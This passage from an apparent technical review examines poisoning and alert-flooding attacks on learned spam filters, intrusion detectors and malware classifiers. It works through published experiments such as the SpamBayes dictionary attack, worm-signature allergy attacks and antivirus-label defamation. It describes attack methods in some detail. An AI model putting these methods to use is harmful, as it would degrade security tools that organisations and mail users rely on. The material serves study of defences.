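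These results assume that all new data comes from the attacker. When legitimate events keep arriving, they pull the centre back. Let *v* be the attacker's share of the incoming data. An attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/*n* of a radius, and a legitimate event pulls it back on average by *D*/*n*, so the pull strengthens as the centre moves. Push and pull balance when *v* = (1 − *v*)*D*, and the expected shift therefore never exceeds:

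*v* / (1 − *v*)

An attacker who sends 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by no more than 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. Solving the formula for *v* gives *D*/(1 + *D*), which has the same form as the Kearns and Li limit. In both cases, attack data outweighs a limited amount of legitimate evidence.

| Shift in radii | Attack points if the detector keeps all data (10,000 at the start) | Attack points if it keeps the latest 10,000 | Share of traffic needed when legitimate events keep arriving |
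|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,050 | 1,000 | over 9% |
| 0.5 | 6,490 | 5,000 | over 33% |
| 1 | 17,180 | 10,000 | over 50% |
| 2 | 63,890 | 20,000 | over 67% |

Real intrusions may require only a small shift. Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 legitimate web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 kinds of exploit, adjusted to resemble normal requests in everything but the malicious content. The exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. By the formula, an attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. When Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack with the exploit that needed 15.2%, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, as the formula predicted.

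On a network with 1,000,000 legitimate events a day, an attacker would need to get roughly 58,000 to 179,000 events a day accepted to reach those shares. Kloft and Laskov expect that volume to be prohibitive on a highly visible site. The attacker would need far fewer events against a detector that builds a separate model for each server, because they could target a server that receives little traffic.

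The formula also assumes that the detector learns from all legitimate events, including those that now lie outside the sphere. If it rejects those events, they stop pulling the centre back, and the attack can accelerate. Kloft and Laskov prevent this with a cap on the false positive rate. When the rate exceeds the cap, the system restores a safe earlier version of the detector and pauses learning while detection continues. With a cap of 0.5%, an attacker who sends 15% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.182 radii, compared with 0.176 if the detector lost no legitimate events.

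They chose a cap of 0.5% after measuring how far poisoning raised false positives from a starting rate of 0.1%, because they wanted one that minor disturbances would not trip. The cap was meant to stop the detector from coming to accept an intrusion, and it may be too loose to keep a detector worth running. On the illustrative network, it would permit 5,000 false alarms a day, above the 3,590 at which alerting stops being worthwhile.

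A stricter cap on the false-positive rate takes more data to check. Kloft and Laskov estimated the rate from 500 held-out requests, but at the limit of 0.017% for the illustrative staff, an operator would expect only one false positive in about 5,900 legitimate events. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for 24 hours for example, until the estimate is reliable. The operator also has to know which of the held events are legitimate. If the estimate counted an attacker's harmless but strange-looking events as false positives, the attacker could push the estimate over the cap at will. The detector would keep running but stop adapting, and it would raise more false alarms as legitimate traffic changed.

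Kloft and Laskov do not analyse attacks meant to get a detector switched off. They bound how far an attacker can move the centre towards an intrusion. To estimate the number of false alarms from such a bound, an assessor would have to measure how much of the network's legitimate traffic lies near the edge.

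## The spam filter experiment that made a learned tool unusable

Nelson and colleagues directly measured how many errors poisoning causes in an e-mail filter. They attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, which they chose partly because it relied on learning alone. After they added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

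### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words. For every word, it compares the share of spam that contains it with the share of legitimate mail that contains it:

raw score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

A word that has appeared only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that has appeared only in spam scores 1. A word seen once or twice is weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a preset value. If *N* training messages contain the word, its smoothed score *f* is:

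*f* = (*sx* + *N* × raw score) / (*s* + *N*)

Here *x* is the score the filter assumes for an unknown word, and *s* is the weight it gives to that assumption.

To judge a new message, the filter takes at most 150 of its words, those with smoothed scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests. For *n* words it calculates:

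*H* = 1 − *F*(−2 Σ ln *f*)

message score = (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2

*F* is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, and *S* is calculated like *H* but with 1 − *f* in place of *f*. If the words all have low scores, *H* is near 0 and *S* is near 1, so the message scores close to 0. If the words all have high scores, the message scores close to 1. Strong evidence both for and against spam gives a score of about 0.5. By default, SpamBayes passes messages that score up to 0.15, marks those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure". Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, while others leave them in the inbox.

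### Why correct labels do not protect the filter

The filter counts only whether a word occurred in a spam message, and cannot tell whether the word had anything to do with the message being spam. If a spammer pastes ordinary words into a message and it is correctly labelled as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Such filters are "trained by the bad guys", according to a post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

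Suppose a project's name appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate training messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, so its raw score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the name, and the user correctly labels them all as spam. The name now appears in 1.98% of spam messages (101 of 5,101) and 1% of legitimate ones, which raises its raw score to 1.98 / (1.98 + 1), or about 0.66.

The same 101 messages affect other words very differently, depending on how common the words were before:

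| Legitimate messages with the word (of 5,000) | Original spam with the word (of 5,000) | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4,000 | 3,500 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The attack hardly changes the scores of everyday words, and the filter ignores those words anyway because they score between 0.4 and 0.6. The attack does its damage by changing the scores of rarer words, which the filter had relied on to recognise legitimate mail.

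A legitimate message might contain only ten informative words, each like the project name. If *x* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, each word has a smoothed score of about 0.01 before the attack, and the message scores almost 0. After the attack, each word scores 0.66 and the message scores 0.82, so the filter marks it "unsure". If each of the ten words had appeared in only one earlier legitimate message, the message would score almost 1 after the attack and go to the spam folder.

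The attacker doesn't have to know which words matter. Each word's score depends only on its own counts, so adding a word to an attack message doesn't weaken the attack's effect on the other words. Nelson and colleagues concluded that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should ideally include every possible word. No real message could do that, so they tried two approximations, called dictionary attacks. One used the 98,568 words in Aspell, an English spelling dictionary, and the other used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts to Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

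### What 101 messages did to the filter

The mail came from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 messages (39,399 legitimate and 52,790 spam) based on the e-mail archive of Enron, a US energy company. The main experiment used 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam. Nelson and colleagues evaluated the filter by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the messages into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. They compared a filter trained only on the original mail with filters also trained on attack messages. They assumed that the attacker could write any message body but could not control the headers.

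Every version of the attack sharply reduced the filter's accuracy at 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set. The Usenet list produced the 36% figure. The Aspell dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings people use in real mail. A simulated attack containing every possible word soon made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam.

The 36% appears to include messages marked "unsure" as well as those marked as spam. Nelson and colleagues argue that an unsure label costs the user nearly as much as a false positive, but only the latter sends a message to the spam folder. The group later published a breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% attack messages:

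| Training data | Legitimate mail passed | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Spam marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| With Aspell attack | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| With Usenet attack | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| With every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

In these runs the poisoned filter caught more spam than the clean one. A spammer who uses this attack therefore gets fewer advertisements through while the victim keeps using the filter, and benefits only if the victim switches it off or starts searching the spam folder.

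Nelson and colleagues judged that at 1% most users would gain no advantage from continuing to use the filter. They did not observe any users or base this threshold on measured harm. The judgement is easy to defend for some people, such as someone who receives 100 legitimate and 100 spam messages a week and must not lose any legitimate ones. Under the Usenet attack in the table, the filter would put 24 legitimate messages in the spam folder with 99 spam messages, and mark another 29 legitimate messages as unsure. To find them all, this person would have to look through all 200 messages, as they would without a filter. Someone who receives important mail only from a few known senders might tolerate the same errors, or might add those senders to a list of exceptions.

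About 20% of the messages in that spam folder are legitimate, a far smaller share of false alarms than in many intrusion detectors that organisations keep running. The experiment shows that poisoning can make a learned filter that blocks messages unusable, but it is much weaker evidence that operators would abandon a network detector that only sends alerts, even if poisoning raised its errors by the same amount.

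### A targeted attack that leaves the filter running

Nelson and colleagues also tested a "focused" attack, meant to suppress one particular message. In their example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its staff, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The attack messages can be short because they need only the words that the bid is likely to contain.

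The experiment used 20 legitimate messages as targets and a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. The paper describes 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so the attacker's share in this result is uncertain. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The group later repeated the test with longer target messages and an inbox of 10,000. In that test, 101 attack messages containing half of a target's words changed its classification more than 90% of the time.

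Like the merchant in the earlier example, this attacker needs the filter to stay in service. Words in the attack messages get higher spam scores, while the scores of other words fall slightly, so the rest of the victim's mail arrives much as before. The results of the focused attack show how precisely an outsider can manipulate this filter, but they provide little evidence about whether one can get it removed.

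A later chapter by the group, *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009), adds an attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox. The attack requires the victim to train on some of the attacker's messages as legitimate mail. A spammer who can arrange this doesn't need to get the filter switched off.

### Most of the words came from the attacker

The attack messages made up 1% of the training set by number but contained more than three-quarters of its words. Nelson and colleagues report that at 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the clean mail together, and the Aspell attack seven times as many. These figures imply that an average clean message had about 290 words and that each attack message was more than 300 times as long.

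A user or mail server could spot such messages by size alone. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect, though they consider the number of messages more visible. They later tested a shorter list of the 25,000 most common Usenet words. When attack messages made up 1% of the total, this list caused the filter to misclassify 19% of legitimate mail, about half as much as the longer list did.

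An attacker could also spread the dictionary over many messages of normal length, but the scoring formula limits the effect. If each attack message contains 290 words drawn evenly from the Aspell dictionary, any particular word appears in only 0.29% of those messages. The project name in the earlier example appears in 1% of legitimate mail, so its raw score could never exceed about 0.23, however many messages the attacker sent. Words that are rarer in legitimate mail would remain vulnerable, and an attacker who knew the victim's vocabulary could use a much shorter list.

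The attack's effect also depends on how much clean mail the filter has trained on. If the filter had trained on 50,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam messages in the same proportions, 101 attack messages would raise the project name's score only to 0.17, and the attacker would need ten times as many to reach 0.66. A filter that keeps years of mail is therefore harder to poison than one that is newly installed or retrains only on recent messages.

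### The dispute over statistical filters

People had argued about "Bayesian poisoning" for years before the Berkeley experiment. In 2002 Paul Graham, the programmer who popularised statistical spam filters, argued in a passage quoted by Virus Bulletin that spammers could not guess the words that make a given person's mail look innocent, such as the names of friends or the terms of their trade. A dictionary attack avoids much of this difficulty by including nearly every common word. Graham's point still helps explain the gap between the 36% achieved with the Usenet list and the near-total failure when the attack included every possible word, because public lists lack the names and private jargon that continue to identify legitimate mail.

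*A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) had already shown that adding common words to spam could cause false positives. The researchers, at Dalhousie University, used a public set of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. They added 102 words, drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, to every spam message.

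The precision figures given earlier can be converted to false positive rates, which are easier to compare with the Berkeley results. In the first test, the filter wrongly marked about 87 legitimate messages as spam before the attack and 235 after it, a rise from 3.6% to 9.8%. In the second, where the filter first discarded uninformative words, the rate rose from 1.2% to 3.7%. These increases are smaller than those in the Berkeley experiment, and the attacker had to alter all of the spam to cause them. But the attack messages were close to normal length, so a size limit would not have stopped them.

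A talk by Apache SpamAssassin (2004), the project behind another widely used spam filter, lists this method as "an attack that does work". The talk cites the Dalhousie report, and Justin Mason, who co-wrote that report, was a SpamAssassin developer, so the talk is not independent confirmation.

Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers would use the attack, because all the most active senders would have to cooperate and each would have a reason to cheat. In their experiment, the poisoned filter still caught every spam message, so a sender would have a better chance of reaching readers by leaving out the extra words while competitors did the poisoning. The dictionary attack weakens this objection, because one sender can supply 1% of a person's mail without anyone's help. But spammers still have little incentive to use it, because if the victim switches off the filter, every other spammer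 benefits as much as the attacker. An attacker who wants to disrupt an organisation, or to deliver one harmful message to it, has a stronger motive than an ordinary spammer.

In 2006 John Graham-Cumming reviewed the published tests for Virus Bulletin and concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He noted that opinions tended to follow commercial interest, with companies that sold Bayesian filters denying that poisoning worked and companies that sold other kinds saying it did. He represented POPFile, a statistical filter. Most of the attacks he reviewed tried to get spam delivered, as did the new one he tested. That attack took 341,700 additional one-word messages to get 101 spam messages past a filter, which supports calling the method impractical but has little bearing on false positives. He also advised regular retraining as a defence, but this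 can backfire against a dictionary attack because retraining adds the attacker's words to the filter.

In 2004, the SpamBayes developers were sceptical of a different test, in which Wittel and Wu had reported that adding 50 common English words to a spam message could get it past the filter. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, replied that common words should have had middling scores, which SpamBayes mostly ignores. In the same discussion, Meyer (2004) objected that the researchers seemed to have trained the filter on every message, which he considered poor practice. Montanaro's reasoning is sound for everyday words, as the table of word scores illustrates, but a dictionary attack works through rarer ones. When a user complained that spammers were adding stories and lists of innocent words, Montanaro (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*,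 reported no such trouble and asked whether the user was still training on misclassified spam. Such training is sensible against evasion, but it also gives a poisoner the training examples that the attack requires.

Mason brought the Berkeley paper to the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008, in a message titled *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008). He called the attack very similar to the one he had co-authored and wrote that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each message, and thought it might be worth adopting the paper's defence of screening messages for their effect on accuracy. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something similar by intuition when training his filter by hand.

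Mason's observation is evidence that the attack was rare, though he could easily have missed a small campaign against one organisation. The Berkeley researchers collected several suspicious messages that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010. The messages were strings of unrelated words with no advertisement, as one would expect from a poisoning attempt. The researchers saw too few of them to poison a large commercial filter, and nobody in the dispute reported a user who had given up a filter because of them.

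### How mail filtering has changed

The attack worked against a filter that classified mail by its words alone and learned from the mail of one person or organisation. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues noted that SpamAssassin used its learned component as only one part of its strategy. It adds that component's score to the scores of many hand-written rules, so poisoned word counts have less influence on the final decision.

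Large hosted services such as Gmail and Outlook now filter much of the world's mail. They consider the sender's reputation and check whether a message really comes from the domain it claims, which helps legitimate messages with suspicious words get through. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Large hosted services can also pool spam reports from many users. If a filter trained on 100 million messages, an attacker would need about a million to reach the 1% used in the experiment. But pooling also lets an attacker who controls many accounts choose labels by reporting messages as spam or legitimate, which the Berkeley attacker could not do.

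Who decides to switch off the filter has also changed. A SpamBayes user who lost confidence in the program could simply uninstall it. On a hosted service, users can create exceptions or search the spam folder, but the provider usually decides whether the filter runs and which version is in use. The provider sees errors across many mailboxes and can restore an earlier version, so an attacker would have to make a specialist team give up filtering for everyone. Small organisations that run their own word-based filter and retrain it on incoming mail are still much closer to the conditions of the 2008 experiment.

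## Poisoning results for intrusion and malware detectors

Two years before the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, researchers found that an attacker could make network defences reject legitimate traffic in much the same way. These defences learned to recognise worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers without a user's help.

### Worm signatures that blocked legitimate traffic

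A signature is a pattern that a detector looks for in traffic, such as a string of bytes found in every copy of a worm. A worm can infect many machines before an analyst has written a signature for it, so researchers built tools that generate signatures automatically. The NDSS slides for *Limits of Learning-based Signature* list Earlybird, Autograph and Honeycomb among the earliest such tools, from around 2003. These tools extract strings that are common in suspicious traffic and rare in normal traffic. The resulting signature might flag any connection that contains both "aaaa" and "bbbb".

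Anyone who can get traffic flagged as suspicious can influence the signatures that a generator extracts from it. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed how to use this to block legitimate traffic. Many generators flag suspicious traffic by one method and extract the signature by another. They may, for example, flag a machine because it contacts many addresses, then extract strings from the content alone. An attacker can therefore behave like a worm while sending strings copied from ordinary web requests. The generator turns those strings into a signature, and a firewall that applies it blocks legitimate users.

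A few samples are enough for this attack, whatever their share of the training data, if they produce one bad signature. The damage then depends on how much legitimate traffic contains the string. If 1% of the legitimate traffic on the illustrative network contained it, the firewall would block 10,000 legitimate events a day, about 28 times the number at which blocking stops being worthwhile.

Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), showed that an attacker can mislead a signature generator even when the training samples are correctly labeled. They attacked Polygraph, which was designed for worms that change their appearance with each copy. The attacker's samples were all worm traffic, but they also contained strings chosen to mislead the learner. Depending on the strings, the generator could miss later copies of the worm or flag normal traffic. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also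 works with correctly labeled samples.

One defence is to test each new signature against a recording of normal traffic and discard it if it matches. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they presented two attacks that get past it. A recording might not be enough because it cannot contain web pages published after it was made, and it may lack pages that people rarely visit.

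Operators can read the offending signature and delete it while the rest of the system keeps working, a remedy they lack with most learned detectors. If the attacker keeps provoking new signatures, however, the operators may decide to approve each one by hand, and they would then lose the speed that automation was meant to provide.

### A literature mostly about missed intrusions

Most later research concerns attacks that help intrusions go undetected. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, reviewed attacks on detectors of network intrusions, malware and spam. They found that the literature focused mainly on integrity attacks and documented few availability attacks. They also wrote that availability attacks usually provoke a response, such as temporarily shutting down and recalibrating the model, but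 they did not measure this.

A drop in a detector's performance under poisoning is therefore often the wrong kind of evidence for whether operators would switch it off. For example, *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who cannot change labels. In each round of retraining, the attacker adds events that lie close to known intrusions but that the detector still accepts as normal. The boundary moves towards the intrusions, and after several rounds the detector misses many of them. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and the detection rate. Their attack enlarges the region that the detector treats as normal, so it should reduce false alarms if it affects them at all.

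Backdoor attacks are also meant to make a detector miss intrusions, by teaching it to pass any event that carries a hidden trigger. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. The detector's performance on clean traffic hardly changed, so operators would have no reason to distrust it.

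### What accuracy leaves out

Other experiments try to degrade a detector's overall performance, which could include raising its false positives. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (April 2026), Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues compared four ways of poisoning detectors for connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. On each of three public datasets, all with more than a million records, they trained logistic regression, a neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees, then retrained the models on poisoned data.

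Label flipping, which gives training records the wrong label, did the most damage. Accuracy fell by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy, and the tree-based methods lost less. Adding artificial outliers did less damage than label flipping. Altering malicious records to resemble benign ones had a marked effect on only one of the three datasets.

The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It does not give the share of poisoned records or a false positive rate, so an assessor cannot tell whether the poisoned detectors raised more false alarms or missed more attacks. Malicious records that resemble benign ones could teach the detector to flag ordinary traffic if they keep the label "malicious", or to pass attacks if they are labelled "benign".

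Accuracy is the share of all events that the detector judges correctly. With *p* now standing for the share of intrusions in the test set, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

accuracy = *pd* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

On the illustrative network *p* is so small that accuracy is almost exactly 1 − *f*, and an operator could read the false positive rate from it directly. Research datasets contain far more intrusions. One of the evaluation sets that Li and colleagues used had 2,000 normal records and 4,820 intrusions. The following two detectors would have the same accuracy on it:

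| | Flags too much | Misses too much |
|---|---|---|
| Normal records marked as intrusions | 200 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| Intrusions missed | 0 of 4,820 | 200 of 4,820 |
| Accuracy on the test set | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| False alarms a day on the illustrative network | about 100,000 | 0 |

Operators would soon give up on a detector that raised 100,000 false alarms a day, whereas the other detector would be among the best they could hope for. Reporting precision does not solve the problem, because precision also depends on how common intrusions are in the test set. The detector that flags too much has a precision of 96% on the test set, but on the illustrative network only one in 10,000 of its alarms would be true.

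### From under 700 false alarms a day to 993,000

In their August 2026 study of a continually trained detector, Ariffin and colleagues also report accuracy without a false positive rate. But they give the number of network flows in each class of the test set, which is enough to calculate limits on the false positive rate. Of the 227,723 flows, 174,421 were benign.

Before the attack on its stored labels, the detector misclassified about 114 flows. Even if all of these were benign, its false positive rate was at most about 0.07%. After the attack, it classified only about 1,200 flows correctly, so the rate was at least 99.3%. On the illustrative network, false alarms would rise from at most 700 a day to at least 993,000.

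Ariffin and colleagues chose each wrong label at random from the other classes, so every stored benign example returned to training labeled as some kind of attack, which explains the direction of the damage. Increasing the store from 1% to 10% of each class's training data made almost no difference.

They conclude that a single corruption of the store disables the detector outright, but in their experiment they flipped the labels again each time the detector rebuilt its store. To reproduce this result, an attacker would have to keep access through several updates. As noted earlier, the test conditions also contributed to the collapse.

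In the same paper, a backdoor attack left accuracy at 97.8% with the largest store, and Ariffin and colleagues warn that someone watching only overall accuracy would notice almost nothing. But the false positive rate could have been as high as 2.9% at that accuracy, which would mean 29,000 false alarms a day on the illustrative network. The errors may instead have been mostly missed attacks, as the attacker intended. The accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error was more common, though an operator would know within a day.

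### Getting harmless software flagged as malware

Developers of learned malware detectors need labels for very large numbers of files and often get them from antivirus products. A common source is VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with more than 70 antivirus engines. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this practice without any access to the detector or its training data. They tested the attack both for getting malware accepted and for getting a harmless program flagged, which they call defamation.

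Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, so a short run of bytes can determine whether they flag a file. Many learned detectors use features drawn from much more of the file, and the same few bytes hardly change those features. The attacker inserts bytes that the engines associate with malware into copies of a harmless program and submits the copies for scanning, and the engines label them malicious. A detector trained on the copies with those labels learns to classify similar files as malware, including the original, unaltered program.

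AndroVenom, an earlier attack on Android detectors, also used antivirus labels for defamation. It placed malicious files in a part of the app that common learned detectors do not examine. According to Yang and colleagues, AndroVenom fails against a detector that examines this part, while their own attack does not depend on the detector ignoring part of the app.

Yang and colleagues tried to change the labels that 13 antivirus engines give harmless files. They found bytes that worked against ten of the engines, and for those ten they changed the label in 86% of attempts on average. The success rate was close to 100% for four engines, including Microsoft Defender, but only 54% for Kaspersky. They found nothing that worked against ESET, F-Prot or Avira.

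They also submitted 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal. The average number of engines flagging each one rose from 0 to 25.9. People who build training sets from VirusTotal commonly treat a file as malware if about ten or more engines flag it, so the altered programs would typically be labeled malware.

**Training on them.** The main experiment used 241,070 Windows programs, half of them malware, and eight learned detectors of varied design. The targets were 30 harmless programs and 30 pieces of malware, all of which the clean detectors had classified correctly. Yang and colleagues added between 5 and 100 altered copies of each target to the training data and retrained every detector from scratch. They did this once with labels from Microsoft Defender and once with the combined labels of all 13 engines. The last two columns give the share of the harmless targets that the detectors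 flagged after training, averaged over the eight detectors:

| Copies of each target | Share of training data, per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Flagged, Defender labels | Flagged, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 74.6% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.4% | 80.8% | 71.3% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 1.0% | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.9% | 95.8% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.7% | 97.5% | 87.5% |

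Defaming harmless targets worked better than hiding malware when there were few copies. With five copies and labels from Defender, the detectors flagged 75% of the harmless targets and passed 55% of the malware targets.

The paper's headline figure of 0.06% is the share of the training data made up of altered copies of one target. The training data held the copies for all 60 targets together, so the total at that setting was 3.7%. A separate test, which targeted only the main scanning process of Kaspersky's antivirus product, suggests that the smaller share is enough to get one program flagged. With five altered copies, five of the eight detectors flagged it under Defender labels and six under the 13-engine labels. With 100 copies, all eight did.

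The experiment with combined labels was a weaker test of defamation than it appears. Yang and colleagues counted a file as malicious if any one of the 13 engines flagged it. This rule makes it harder to pass malware off as harmless but easier to discredit a harmless program, because fooling one engine is enough. They still inserted the bytes for every engine they could fool. They suggest that these larger changes made the copies less like the original, which may explain why defamation succeeded less often. An attacker who inserted fewer bytes might do better.

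### Would a few flagged programs get a detector switched off?

The attack barely affected the detectors' performance on other files. The average F1 score was 97.43% before poisoning and never fell below 97.28%. Yang and colleagues wanted the effect to be small because a visible drop might lead the victim to discover the attack. In the Berkeley group's terms, defamation is therefore a targeted availability attack. Like the merchant in the earlier example, the attacker needs the detector to stay on.

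F1 can also hide a change in false positives that operators would notice. The test set contained almost equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, so if the detection rate stayed the same, a fall in F1 from 97.43% to 97.28% would mean the false positive rate rose by about 0.3 percentage points, or about 3,000 more false alarms per million harmless files scanned. The fall could equally be due to missed malware or ordinary variation between training runs.

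False alarms were already a larger problem for the clean detectors. If a detector with an F1 score of 97.43% makes both kinds of error at the same rate, its false positive rate is about 2.6%, or 26,000 false alarms per million harmless files. A commercial product would need a much stricter threshold. The paper does not show how well defamation works at such a threshold, where flagging the target would probably take stronger evidence.

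Defamation could still produce many alarms if the target were a popular program. Suppose the illustrative network's million daily events were program launches, and one office application accounted for 1% of them. Flagging that application would cause 10,000 false alarms a day, well above the 3,590 at which alerting stops being worthwhile. But these alarms would all concern the same file, so an analyst could investigate one, dismiss the rest together and add an exception for the program, at far less than $50 an alarm. If the detector blocks what it flags, the application would stop working on every machine until somebody added the exception, which would give the operators a stronger reason to turn off blocking.

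An attacker could make exceptions less practical by targeting many programs. Five altered copies of each of 1,000 popular programs would make up about 3% of a training set as large as the experiment's. If the success rate at five copies held, the detectors would flag more than half of those programs. That would come close to an indiscriminate attack on the software people use most. Yang and colleagues tested only 60 targets at a time because they considered heavier poisoning unrealistic, so nobody yet knows whether the method works on this scale.

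The experiment did not vary the size of the clean training set, so it is also unclear how well the attack would work against a larger one. If the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, reaching 0.06% of a training set of 20 million files would take 12,000 copies per target. If the number of copies matters more than their share, 100 might still be enough.

Yang and colleagues drew the 30 harmless targets from their test files, so the detectors had not trained on the genuine programs. A security company would probably have genuine copies of popular software in its training data, labelled as harmless, and these would weaken the effect of the attacker's copies. Defamation may therefore be easiest against new or little-known programs, but false alarms about those programs are the least likely to make an organisation give up its detector.

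### How closely the experiments resemble a working network

Many of these studies rely on old or artificial traffic. Li and colleagues used KDDCUP99, a revised version of it, and a dataset from Kyoto University. KDDCUP99 derives from the same 1998 DARPA evaluation as Ulvila and Gaffney's example. Ariffin and colleagues used a benchmark from 2017, and they acknowledge that it contains only attacks from that period and that other researchers have reported mislabelled flows. The sample that Wulnye and colleagues took from one dataset has 1,048,575 records, exactly the number of rows that fit below a header in an Excel worksheet, which suggests that a spreadsheet program truncated the file.

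Old data matters less when showing that poisoning can work than when estimating how many false alarms it would cause. The false positive rate depends on how varied an organisation's legitimate traffic is and how much of it resembles an attack, which can't be learned from a benchmark recorded elsewhere.

The label-flipping experiments also give the attacker unusual power. Li and colleagues considered it difficult in practice for an attacker to change training labels. Apruzzese and colleagues argued more broadly that detectors sit behind several layers of defence, and that an attacker who has broken through them and can modify the detector does not need these methods. This broader objection applies to Ariffin and colleagues' attacker, who can rewrite stored examples, but not to Yang and colleagues' attacker, who only submits files to a public service and lets the antivirus engines assign the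 labels.

Yang and colleagues showed separately that VirusTotal's engines flag the altered programs and that a detector trained on such programs flags the originals. They did not show that a real developer would collect the altered files. Developers may remove near-duplicates, check where a file came from, or scan it again after the antivirus companies have corrected their mistakes. Yang and colleagues list such checks as a subject for future work.

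None of these experiments included an operator, and each tested the poisoned detector immediately after training. An organisation that compared every retrained detector with the previous version on clean data before deploying it would catch the collapse that Ariffin and colleagues produced. The same comparison would probably miss Yang and colleagues' attack, because the attack hardly changed the F1 score. To get a detector switched off, an attacker needs to cause errors that pre-release tests miss but operators cannot ignore. Making the detector flag a few very popular programs comes closest to this, because a test set may count each program only once, while operators receive alarms from every machine that runs it.

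## Flooding and overload without poisoning

An attacker can flood operators with alarms without touching the detector's training data. Alert flooding doesn't change the detector, so testing each retrained version before release cannot catch it. An attacker can also send input that takes so long to inspect that the detector falls behind. Both methods are older than the 2006 question and work against detectors that don't learn.

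### Setting off alarms on demand

Snort is a free network detector whose hand-written rules anyone can read. *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) describes a tool that could set off almost all of those rules and so raise several hundred different alarms. Its packets only had to contain the features that the rules look for.

Patton and colleagues did not release their tool, but they knew of three similar ones, called Stick, Snot and Trichinosis. The FBI and the US National Infrastructure Protection Center had already issued warnings at the prospect of these three being released. Stick could imitate 450 attacks from random addresses within two seconds. The five analysts in the earlier example would need two and a half days to read that many alarms one by one.

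In practice, operators would probably notice the burst and close the alarms together. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise a Stick flood and soon find a countermeasure. They worried more about an attacker who sets off fewer, carefully chosen alarms. For example, the attacker might repeat some harmless activity until the administrator filters out the alarm it causes, then use the same activity in a real intrusion. Filtering out the alarm is muting, one of the degrees of switching off, and the attacker can bring it about without any poisoning.

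Patton and colleagues also wrote that false alarms can hide a real attack, make an innocent machine look like the attacker, or discredit the detector's logs as evidence. They added that an attacker can poison an anomaly detector by feeding it false data while it is training. Their experiment showed only that the tool could set off the alarms in one version of Snort. No administrator took part, and the researchers could not say whether anyone was already using the method.

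Flooding tools need updating when the detector's rules change. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, ran Snot against a slightly newer version of Snort than the one it was written for. Snot set off the correct alarm for 528 of 1,212 rules (43.6%). That is too few for their purpose, testing a detector, but 528 kinds of alarm are enough for a flood.

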